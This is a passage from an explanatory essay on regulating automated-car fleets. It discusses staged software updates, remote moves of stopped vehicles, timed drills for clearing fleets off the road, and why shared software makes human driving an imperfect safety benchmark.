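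Caution in releasing an update that repairs a known fault leaves cars driving with that fault for longer. If Waymo released a correction to a quarter of its 4,488 cars each week, the last quarter would drive with the fault for three weeks longer than the first. An authority can reduce this risk by restricting the affected cars in the meantime, as California's freeway ban does for the fault in construction zones.

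Keeping some cars on the previous version also prevents a fault in the new one from stopping the whole fleet. It does not protect against a fault in a server that both versions rely on, so companies would also have to introduce changes to servers, maps and fleet-wide commands in stages, for example one district at a time.

### Practising how to clear the road

EU law lets a remote operator ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, a car takes three minutes to travel 300 m and ten minutes to travel a kilometre. It could reach a side street quickly enough, but on an elevated road it would hold up traffic for much of the way. The move also requires a working connection and an available operator.

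An authority could require a drill to test whether a company can clear its cars from the road. On a quiet night, the company would stop 100 cars at places the authority chooses and switch off the data connection in some of them. The authority would time how long the company takes to reopen every lane. The company would have to repeat the drill as its fleet grows, because a team that can clear 100 cars in 20 minutes may be overwhelmed by 300. A night drill cannot reproduce rush hour, when tow trucks also get stuck, so the limit should leave a margin.

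### Is better than human good enough?

Human traffic isn't guaranteed to be stable either. Ordinary drivers created jams on the Japanese ring without any obstacle, and drivers don't have to prove string stability to get a licence. The rules also use human driving as the standard. The UN draft requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. EU law defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. If automated cars crash less often and cause fewer jams, keeping them off the road until their stability is proven would lead to more deaths and delays.

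The objection is strong where cars fail one at a time but weaker where they share software, because their faults then occur together. Human drivers differ, and their differences partly cancel out. If half of them have a gain of 1.02 for a certain rhythm and the other half have 0.98, a disturbance with that rhythm shrinks by about 2% after passing through 100 drivers. If 100 cars share one program, they all err in the same direction.

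Software can also change much faster than human habits. A road authority can use decades of observation to predict roughly how human drivers will behave next month, but an update can change a whole fleet's gain from 0.993 to 1.007 overnight.

Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because one good correction improves every car at once. The first correction does not always work, as Waymo's repeated recalls over construction zones show, but a company can issue another.

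Human traffic is still a reasonable standard for crashes and waves, provided that someone measures the waves along whole lines of cars. Demanding perfect string stability would hold automated cars to a standard that human traffic doesn't meet. Human traffic is not a useful comparison for stoppages of a whole fleet, because human drivers don't all wait for an answer from the same office, even when snow or a power cut affects many of them at once. Automated cars can also look better on average than human drivers even if 100 of them block a city's main roads one evening every few years. Regulators would therefore need a separate limit on how many cars may block the road at the same time, and for how long.
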